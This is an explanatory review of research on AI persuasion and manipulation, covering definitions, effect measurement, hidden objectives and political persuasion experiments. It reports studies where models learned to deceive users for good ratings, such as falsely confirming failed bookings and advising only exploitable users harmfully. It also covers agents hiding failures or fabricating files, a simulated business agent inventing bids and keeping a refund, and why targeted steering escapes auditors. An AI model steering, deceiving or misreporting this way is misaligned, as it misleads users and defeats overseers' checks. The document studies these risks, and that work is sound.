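# Persuasion and manipulation by AI agents, and whether people can detect it

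## What persuasion, manipulation and AI agents are, and how influence is measured

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe or do, mostly through conversation. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer, argue and advise in ordinary prose. The operator of such a system can give it standing instructions, including a goal, that its users never see.

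Suppose a reader asks a shopping assistant for a novel. The assistant searches a catalogue, finds five that fit, and recommends one more warmly than the rest because its publisher paid for the recommendation. The reader picks that one and never learns of the payment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a version of this scenario with 2,012 people who read e-books. The scenario raises three questions central to the subject: how strong the influence is, whether people notice it, and what helps people who don't want to be steered.

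### The kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses an incentive that nobody could be expected to resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could resist, at least in theory.

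Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, or causing someone to hold a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

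All of these could occur in the bookshop. An assistant that invents a literary prize for the sponsored novel deceives the reader. One that gives the sponsored novel a glowing paragraph and each of its four rivals a flat half-line tilts the reader's judgement, even if it says nothing false. Locking the reader's account until they buy the novel would be coercion. It is harder to classify an assistant that promotes the novel using only accurate and relevant facts but doesn't disclose the sponsor. By the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, this looks like rational persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and the assistant doesn't meet that standard because it hides the sponsorship.

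Nudging is hard to place in these categories, and philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the word for subtle, non-coercive changes to the setting of a decision that lead people to choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level and a surgeon who mentions a 90 percent survival rate instead of a 10 percent death rate. Putting the sponsored book first in a list works the same way, except that the sponsor gains and the reader may not. Some defenders of nudges argue that they cannot be manipulative, because something has to go at eye level. The encyclopedia entry counters that passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't make it acceptable to shove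 a rival out of the door.

In practice, persuasion and manipulation often occur together. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session, and a chatbot can do both in one reply. Experiments that record only whether people changed their minds therefore cannot show which one caused the change.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They reason that people who do not know about an influence cannot weigh it as they would other considerations, so they carry out someone else's plan while believing the decision is their own.

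In the best example on this side, a woman wants to drink less, and her friends, who know this, secretly fill her news feed with accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. She stays sober that evening and approves of her choice, but she would probably feel tricked if she found out what her friends had done. The concealment seems to be the only explanation for that feeling.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, challenges the view that manipulation is hidden influence with the example of Zaire, an online marketer and expert in targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees many advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children. She knows how the targeting works and that it is driven by profit, and she does her best to ignore it, but she begins to have doubts. The advertisements seem manipulative even though nothing is hidden from her. Nagging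 and guilt trips raise the same problem for the hidden-influence view, since their targets can hardly fail to notice them.

A defender of the hidden-influence view can say that Zaire merely met a bad reason and gave in to it. Klenk's second argument does not depend on intuitions about her. If manipulation is hidden influence, then any influence that the target uncovers was never manipulation. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would count as manipulating him only if the buyer failed to see through it, although the salesman does the same thing in both cases. The view also shifts responsibility towards the victim, who could have prevented the manipulation by being more alert, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Defining manipulation as "attempted hidden influence" would avoid this, but Susser and colleagues hold that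 a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware.

Two rival accounts do not require manipulation to be hidden. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by inducing a false belief or disproportionate guilt. This explains guilt trips well but has more difficulty with nagging, where the target may hold no faulty belief or feeling. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Noggle treats giving in to pressure as a different sort of mistake, acting against one's better judgement.

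Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so. The salesman would have used flattery whether or not it told the buyer anything about the car. This definition is broad enough to include many parents of small children, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. With a language model, it is less clear whether the carelessness that counts is the operator's or the system's.

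The argument from luck is hard to answer. If concealment is part of the definition of manipulation, a survey of how many people noticed the influence also measures how much manipulation took place, and a "Sponsored" label ends manipulation for everyone who understands it. If concealment is only a common method, researchers have to test whether the label works. Recent AI research often includes concealment in the definition anyway. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It is clearer to use two terms. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, often by hiding its aim. A hidden objective is a goal that the AI pursues in a conversation without the user's knowledge. An assistant can pursue a hidden objective with accurate facts, and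 it can also manipulate someone after fully disclosing its goal.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of influence itself from the harm that follows from the resulting belief or action. Either can occur without the other. An assistant may use sound arguments to persuade someone to adopt a healthier diet, which then develops into an eating disorder. The outcome is harmful even though the process was unobjectionable. A reader whom an assistant manipulates into buying a sponsored novel may love the book, in which case only the process was harmful.

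Most philosophers think that process harm counts even when the target benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is tempted to return to an abusive partner until a friend manipulates her into staying away. Few people would condemn the friend on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation, and that preference needs explaining. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, however, denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts much of everyday tact as manipulation. Lawmakers have tended to focus on outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

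Researchers measure process harm and outcome harm differently. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, meaning how often a model uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, meaning how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose proxy because an honest argument may have produced the change. Experimenters also cannot ethically do participants real damage, so they record a shifted opinion or a small sum of money committed instead.

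### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot answers when someone writes to it. Unlike an advertisement, it can adjust its approach to each reply, and it holds too many conversations for people to review them all. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, memory or accounts, with little human direction in between. The boundary between the two is gradual, and many products called chatbots already have some of these features.

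Memory lets a system draw on what the user revealed last week, including worries the user would not think to connect with today's purchase. Tools let it influence which options the user considers. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the model wrote the catalogue searches itself, and each search returned five books, one of which the software had marked as sponsored.

Initiative means the system can raise a subject or send a message without being asked. Persistence means it can spread an effort over months, in steps too small to attract attention. An agent that controls many accounts could pose as several independent people who agree, creating the pressure to conform that El-Sayed and colleagues list as a manipulative strategy.

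In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with several of these features. Participants who already used another AI could provide a summary of their preferences written by that AI. The platform also offered web search and a daily news digest. For eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. But it was a single assistant that relied on users to start conversations. The bookshop experiment lasted only one session. Both experiments provide little evidence about agents that take the initiative or work through many accounts.

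### Measuring how far people move

Many experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If people who talked with the AI average 58 afterward and a control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Simon compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. But an average shift of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

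Researchers also use percentage points for the share of people who do something. In the bookshop, 90 of 402 people who used an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book (22.4 percent), compared with 247 of 404 who talked with a persuasive assistant (61.1 percent), a gap of about 39 points. These points are not interchangeable with points on an agreement scale. At the end of their study, Velez and colleagues gave one group a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. It moved opinion by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points when that scale is converted to run from 0 to 100. On one question from the same scale, the share who favoured the chatbot's side rose by 21 percentage points. The researchers treated support as a vote for the proposal and neutrality as a vote against it, so a small step from neutral to mildly in favour counted as a changed vote.

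Since studies use different scales, many report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around the average. A 10-point shift is an effect of 0.4 when the standard deviation is 25 points, but an effect of 1 when people differ less and the standard deviation is 10. The open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36. If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the ranking to above 64 percent of people. The eight weeks of covert argument had an effect of 0.034, which would move the same person above about 51 percent.

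Every such figure is uncertain, because another sample of people would have given a somewhat different answer. Researchers usually show this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the covert argument, the interval runs from roughly zero to 0.069, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate.

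Another measure, the odds ratio, divides the odds of a choice in one condition by the odds in another. The odds of choosing a sponsored book were 90 to 312 (0.29) with the search page and 247 to 157 (1.57) with the persuasive assistant, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.5. The share of people who chose one rose by a factor of 2.7, so an odds ratio of 5.5 does not mean five and a half times as many buyers. The effect of a given odds ratio on that share also depends on where the share starts. If only 1 percent of people would have bought the product anyway, an odds ratio of 5.5 raises the figure to about 5 percent.

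All of these numbers depend on what the control group did. An active control gives that group a comparable task without the element being tested. In Velez and colleagues' study, the control group chatted with an AI about autumn. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, it turned over information cards that favoured one side, as the AI did in the other groups. If a persuasive chat moved people by 12 points, one-sided cards by 8, and a chat about autumn by 1, the persuasive chat's effect would be 11 points compared with the autumn chat and 4 compared with the cards. The first figure measures the full effect of the persuasion, while the second measures only what a conversation adds to reading one-sided information.

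### Measuring who was reached and who noticed

In ordinary use, many people never see the persuasive message. The effect of assignment compares everyone the researchers assigned to the persuasive system with everyone they didn't, whether or not they saw the message. In the basic-income study, this effect was 0.034. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives just under 0.07 (the published figure is 0.068), which is the effect on people who had such a conversation because of their assignment.

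The division assumes that assignment changed opinions only through those conversations and that it did not stop anyone from having one. Comparing only the people who met the argument with the control group could give a biased estimate, because people who bring up money and jobs with an assistant differ from those who do not. Someone worried about an election needs the effect of assignment, because it includes the people an operator fails to reach. The effect among those reached better shows how persuasive the message is once people receive it.

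Measuring whether people notice steering also requires a control group. A steered user who reports steering is a hit, and an unsteered user who reports it is a false alarm. If 30 of 100 steered users say the assistant was biased, but so do 25 of 100 unsteered users, most of the apparent noticing is general suspicion. Even when the hit rate is well above the false alarm rate, most reports can be wrong if steering is rare. If 50 of 1,000 conversations involve steering, a 30 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate produce 15 correct reports and 95 mistaken ones.

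A stricter test is to ask people what the AI was steering them towards. Salvi and colleagues first asked whether the assistant had shown any bias, and then which products it had favoured. Of the people who used the openly persuasive assistant, 22.3 percent reported bias, and on average 80.1 percent of the products they named were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, so the overall detection score was 17.9 percent.

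Velez and colleagues had people rate, on a five-point scale, whether the platform was trying to persuade them. Covertly steered users gave ratings 0.13 points higher than the control group. Comparing the two groups removes the background level of suspicion but doesn't show which users noticed anything.

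## Theory: how an agent could steer a person, and why the person might not see it

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes how an AI could steer a person in the way a thermostat keeps a house at a set temperature. A thermostat checks the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and checks again. In Rosenberg's version, the target is a sponsor's goal, the person's words and reactions are the readings, and a generative AI takes the place of the heater. Rosenberg worries mostly about smart glasses that could track a wearer's gaze and pulse, but an ordinary text conversation already gives a system enough feedback to run the same loop.

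### The steering loop

Suppose an assistant's operator earns a commission on one brand of mattress, and a user with a sore back asks for advice. The commission gives the assistant its objective. The assistant gathers information by asking where the pain is and by recalling that the user mentioned a new baby and broken nights last week. It then chooses a message to fit, saying that this mattress stops one sleeper from waking the other. When the user says it costs too much, the assistant adjusts by working out the price per night over ten years. If the user still hesitates, the assistant can try again next week, when the user mentions being tired.

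*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes much the same cycle in social media feeds, which track what people click on, infer their interests and reorder the posts. But a feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to the objection the user has just raised and ask for information it lacks. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this makes the loop tighter in conversation, but they have not measured it.

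The adjustment can happen within one conversation or, if the assistant has memory, across several. A developer can also retrain the model on what worked with millions of users. The adjustment then draws on the whole user base, even if the assistant keeps no memory of individual users.

An agent can steer a person without using every step of the loop. The bookshop assistant changed many people's choices in a single session, while eight weeks of covert argument about basic income barely changed anyone's opinion. This suggests that the agent's objective matters at least as much as how elaborate the loop is. It doesn't show that repetition is useless, because a choice between unfamiliar novels is probably much easier to influence than a political opinion.

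### Where the objective comes from

The simplest reason an agent might steer a person is that its operator told it to. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) wrote hidden incentives for everyday advice, including making users dependent on the assistant, getting them to share personal data and getting them to spend more. An assistant told to make users dependent might answer a lonely user by offering to be "the one place you come to". Such an instruction is written down somewhere, so a leak or a court order can expose it.

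Training can give a model an objective that nobody wrote down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

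Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated therapy users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a user was considering something risky, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the harms. In another scenario, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York given the weather.

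Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background, and gave everyone else sound advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

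These experiments show how the incentive can affect a model's behavior when some users reward bad advice. They can't show how many real users would reward it, because the researchers built that tendency into the simulated users. The researchers also describe the scenario about risky choices as unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so they provide no evidence that training teaches a model to steer a person over months.

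Companies do train on signals of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta optimised chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger directly for engagement. Human annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, but the team also selected training examples using a model that predicted whether the user would write back within ten minutes. Seven of the eight new models Meta released increased engagement, by up to 19.4 percent on the team's measure of engagement depth. A funnier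 character would also keep people talking, so these gains aren't evidence of manipulation. But this kind of training rewards replies for holding the user's attention, regardless of how they do it.

Real users sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. However, such ratings do not necessarily make the finished model more likely to behave this way. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts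 written to invite such behaviour. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make the behaviour much more or less common.

An operator could also get more persuasion than it wanted. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small model on truthful arguments about harmless topics, then tested it on simulated users without asking it to persuade anyone. It argued for conspiracy theories in 59 percent of cases, up from 23 percent before the training. They didn't measure whether these attempts would succeed. A company that trains a model to sell shoes might still have reason to check whether the model also tries to persuade people of other things.

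Finally, an agent can form the objective while doing another task, because changing what a person believes would help complete it. Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, has a model run a vending machine business for a year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 earned a record average balance of $11,182 and made up supplier bids, presumably to get better prices. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar but kept the money, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. These customers and suppliers were simulated, but agents have also pressured real people.

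An agent can mislead the user who gave it the task. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically hid the failure, for instance by guessing a result or fabricating a file. This left the user with a false belief that served the agent's task. Nobody had chosen this objective in advance, so searching the operator's instructions would not reveal it.

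### Why the person might not notice

The mattress buyer sees only one answer. To tell whether the commission changed it, they would need to compare it with what the same assistant would have recommended without the commission. Asking again doesn't help, because the same instructions still apply. A competitor's assistant may well give a different answer, but two assistants can disagree for many reasons that have nothing to do with a commission.

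Using the product doesn't show the buyer whether the assistant steered them, either. The mattress may be comfortable, and the buyer never sleeps on the cheaper one that the assistant left out. The assistant has also spent the week fixing spreadsheets and suggesting dinners, and has done both well. The buyer reasonably trusts it because of that work, and extends that trust to the one recommendation that somebody paid for. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that users often mistake manipulative dialogue from an AI for ordinary helpfulness.

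Omission also defeats the most common defence, checking the facts. If every sentence about the mattress is true, a fact-checker has nothing to correct. Any short answer leaves out nearly everything, so a missing alternative doesn't look suspicious in itself.

Other people are unlikely to notice the manipulation and warn the user. Anyone who passes a misleading billboard can complain about it, but Li and colleagues point out that a tailored exchange may be visible mainly to the user and the provider. Even the user may not see the stored profile or the objective behind the replies. In the experiment where Williams and colleagues made 2 percent of users exploitable, the other 98 percent could honestly have vouched for the assistant. Rosenberg adds that a platform could present the same person with a series of different characters. The platform would keep learning which tactics work on that person,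 while the person would start afresh with each character.

People's beliefs about themselves probably make this worse. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect, the tendency to think that persuasive messages influence other people more than oneself. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a related "bias blind spot", the tendency to rate oneself as less prone to common biases than the average person. One explanation is that people look inward for signs of bias and find only their reasons. A buyer who looks inward will remember deciding that undisturbed sleep was worth the money, which was a real reason but one the assistant supplied.

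Sharma and colleagues have some evidence from ordinary use, although no operator had set out to steer these users. They identified about 50 instances of people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. In the larger set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of this received more thumbs-up than average. People who had sent a message that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, were much more likely to express regret, sometimes because the message had gone badly. People seem to notice a problem when something goes badly, but not when they have only adopted a false belief. But the researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who realised later.

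### One user against one auditor

Made-up numbers can illustrate how much harder detection is for an individual. An honest shopping assistant picks the sponsor's product 20 percent of the time, because that product is sometimes the best choice. A steering assistant picks it 60 percent of the time. The user initially sees a 5 percent chance that the assistant is steering, or odds of 1 to 19.

The user can update those odds with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. A sponsored pick is three times as likely from the steering assistant as from one that isn't steering (60 percent against 20), so each one multiplies the odds by 3. Any other pick is half as likely (40 percent against 80) and multiplies them by 0.5. To be 95 percent sure, the user needs odds of 19 to 1, which is 361 times the starting odds. In 15 picks, a steering assistant would typically choose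 the sponsor 9 times and something else 6 times. Together, those picks multiply the odds by about 308, which would make the user 94 percent sure.

So the user needs about 15 picks, more or less depending on luck, and few people buy that many mattresses. The user must also know which products are sponsored, information that a hidden objective conceals, and how often an honest assistant would pick them.

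An auditor who runs the same request 1,000 times sees about 600 sponsored picks instead of 200. With an honest assistant, the count would have a standard deviation of about 13, so chance can't explain the difference. The auditor's advantage is even greater when the steering is mild. If the assistant picks the sponsor 25 percent of the time, the user needs roughly 800 picks to reach the same confidence. The auditor sees about 250 sponsored picks, which is still about four standard deviations above the 200 expected from an honest assistant.

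Targeted steering removes most of this advantage. If the assistant steers only 2 percent of users and the auditor's test accounts resemble the general public, the auditor should expect 208 sponsored picks instead of 200. A gap of 8 could easily be due to chance. The auditor also has to know that the figure would be 200 without steering. Someone inside the company can find this out by running the model without the sponsor's instruction, but an outsider may have to estimate it.

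### Reasons to doubt that steering would work

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than accounts like this imply. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening stopped being worthwhile. Mercier concludes that evolution equipped people to check what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. On this view, most propaganda and advertising fails, and stories of mind control deserve suspicion. James Vicary made up the best-known of these stories, a 1957 study in which hidden messages supposedly got cinema audiences to buy Coca-Cola.

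Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Experiments suggest that AI systems match or beat professional persuaders, but the systems' effects outside the lab look much smaller. Linch therefore rates them as more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional, and says this rating rests largely on a general impression of those effects.

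Mercier's argument is strong where people already have opinions, and it fits the basic-income result. It is weaker for the mattress recommendation, where the buyer has no earlier belief for it to contradict. The assistant gives good reasons and has proved competent all week, and the buyer doesn't know about the commission. The checks Mercier describes are all working, and the recommendation still passes them. Vigilance depends on evidence about the source, and the operator controls most of that evidence.

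Competition probably does limit persuasion in public, because a rival mattress company advertises too and an opposing campaign can answer a candidate's claims. But a rival can't rebut a private message it never sees. Competing for an audience may also make messages less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between competing versions, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. After training, one model's sales pitches beat its earlier ones 56 percent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. The largest change was in the other model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, even though both models had instructions to stay truthful.

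Most of these increases are small in absolute terms, and disinformation in the first model's social media posts fell. The competitors never answered each other's claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about open debate. But it counts against the hope that competition for customers will keep assistants honest without outside checks.

Exposure is the most practical deterrent, because a company that relies on its users' trust could lose it if they find out that it has been steering them. A company can also react quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update three days after completing the release, but in that case people could see the flattery. Before the release, small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new model, and OpenAI went ahead even though some of its expert testers thought it felt slightly off. When an assistant omits a cheaper mattress without saying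 so, users and testers have much less to react to.

Deterrence depends on both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If exposure would cost a company a hundred times what steering earns in a year, steering still pays on average when the yearly chance of exposure is below 1 percent. Scammers and short-lived political campaigns have less of a reputation to protect. The threat of exposure also does little to prevent a behavior that a model learned in training if the operator doesn't know about it.

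## Experiments in which an AI argues about politics

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot typically moves people's opinions on a policy by around 10 points out of 100. This is surprising if people are as hard to fool as Mercier argues, because a chatbot should then struggle to change political opinions they already hold. The effect is much smaller for some opinions, including Americans' preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Three of the five main studies share a lead author, Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

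### The standard design

Suppose a survey asks a woman in Leeds how far she agrees that Britain should charge drivers by the mile, and she answers 40 out of 100. Software then randomly assigns her to one of two text conversations with a language model. In one, the model has instructions to persuade her and answers each objection she types. In the other, the control, a model talks with her about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards she rates the same statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings.

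The design needs a control group because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and a survey about road charges may itself get them thinking. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so anything else that shifts their answers should shift both groups equally. The design is therefore very good at showing that the conversation caused the change.

### What makes a model more persuasive

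In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults. They varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

Persuasiveness increased only gradually with model size. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Differences in later training could matter more. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8 points, although the researchers assumed the two were the same size. They would expect a similar gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

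The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. In new conversations, a model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. The smallest Llama they tested rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method. Training Llama to imitate some 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no measurable effect.

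The result for the small Llama is probably the most worrying for anyone who hopes to control this technology through the large AI companies. A company can train its own chatbot to refuse to write propaganda, but it can't do much about a small model that somebody has downloaded and modified.

The researchers compared a basic prompt ("Be as persuasive as you can") with prompts based on strategies from research on persuasion. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The basic prompt did better than moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before arguing. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

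A conversation also persuaded people more than a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reported that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results may not conflict, because a difference of 3 points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

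Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect an operator could achieve by combining the most effective AI model, training, instructions and personal data. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Most of the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it state more facts, or at least more things that looked like facts. When told to concentrate on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the different strategies, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

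The claims also became less reliable. An AI fact-checker with web access, whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 78 percent under other instructions and 62 percent when it was told to concentrate on information. For GPT-4.5, the share fell by 10 percentage points in one study and 14 in another. In the hypothetical combination built for maximum persuasion, nearly 30 percent of claims would be inaccurate.

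This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths, as co-author David Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. His simpler explanation, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, is that a model that has to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts making things up. The data fit this explanation, because conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims.

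Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training on the persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable. An operator whose position is supported by many true facts might not have to give up any accuracy.

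### Voters and candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested the method in real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Trump or Harris. They instructed the model to be respectful and factual, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). After three rounds of messages, support for the model's candidate had risen by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Support rose mostly among people who had opposed the candidate, and only slightly among existing supporters.

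*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares this with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because points on a preference scale aren't shares of the vote.

The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, who discussed candidates in their countries' 2025 elections. They were largest, reaching double digits, among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This pattern fits Mercier's view fairly well, because most Americans had spent years forming an opinion of Donald Trump, while few had probably thought much about a state law on psychedelics. Scientific American also reports that the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade.

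Of the 27 rhetorical strategies that the researchers identified in the conversations, offering factual information was again among the strongest predictors of success. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information that helps one side. If so, a campaign's model could spread falsehoods even if the campaign didn't ask it to.

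### AI against expert humans

An effect of 10 points might only show that conversation is persuasive, whether it is with an AI or a human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants didn't know whether they were talking with a human or an AI.

To give the humans a good chance, the researchers selected the best amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose their issues and sides, and paid them to research the issues beforehand. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each expert group could win £1,000.

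| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
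| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

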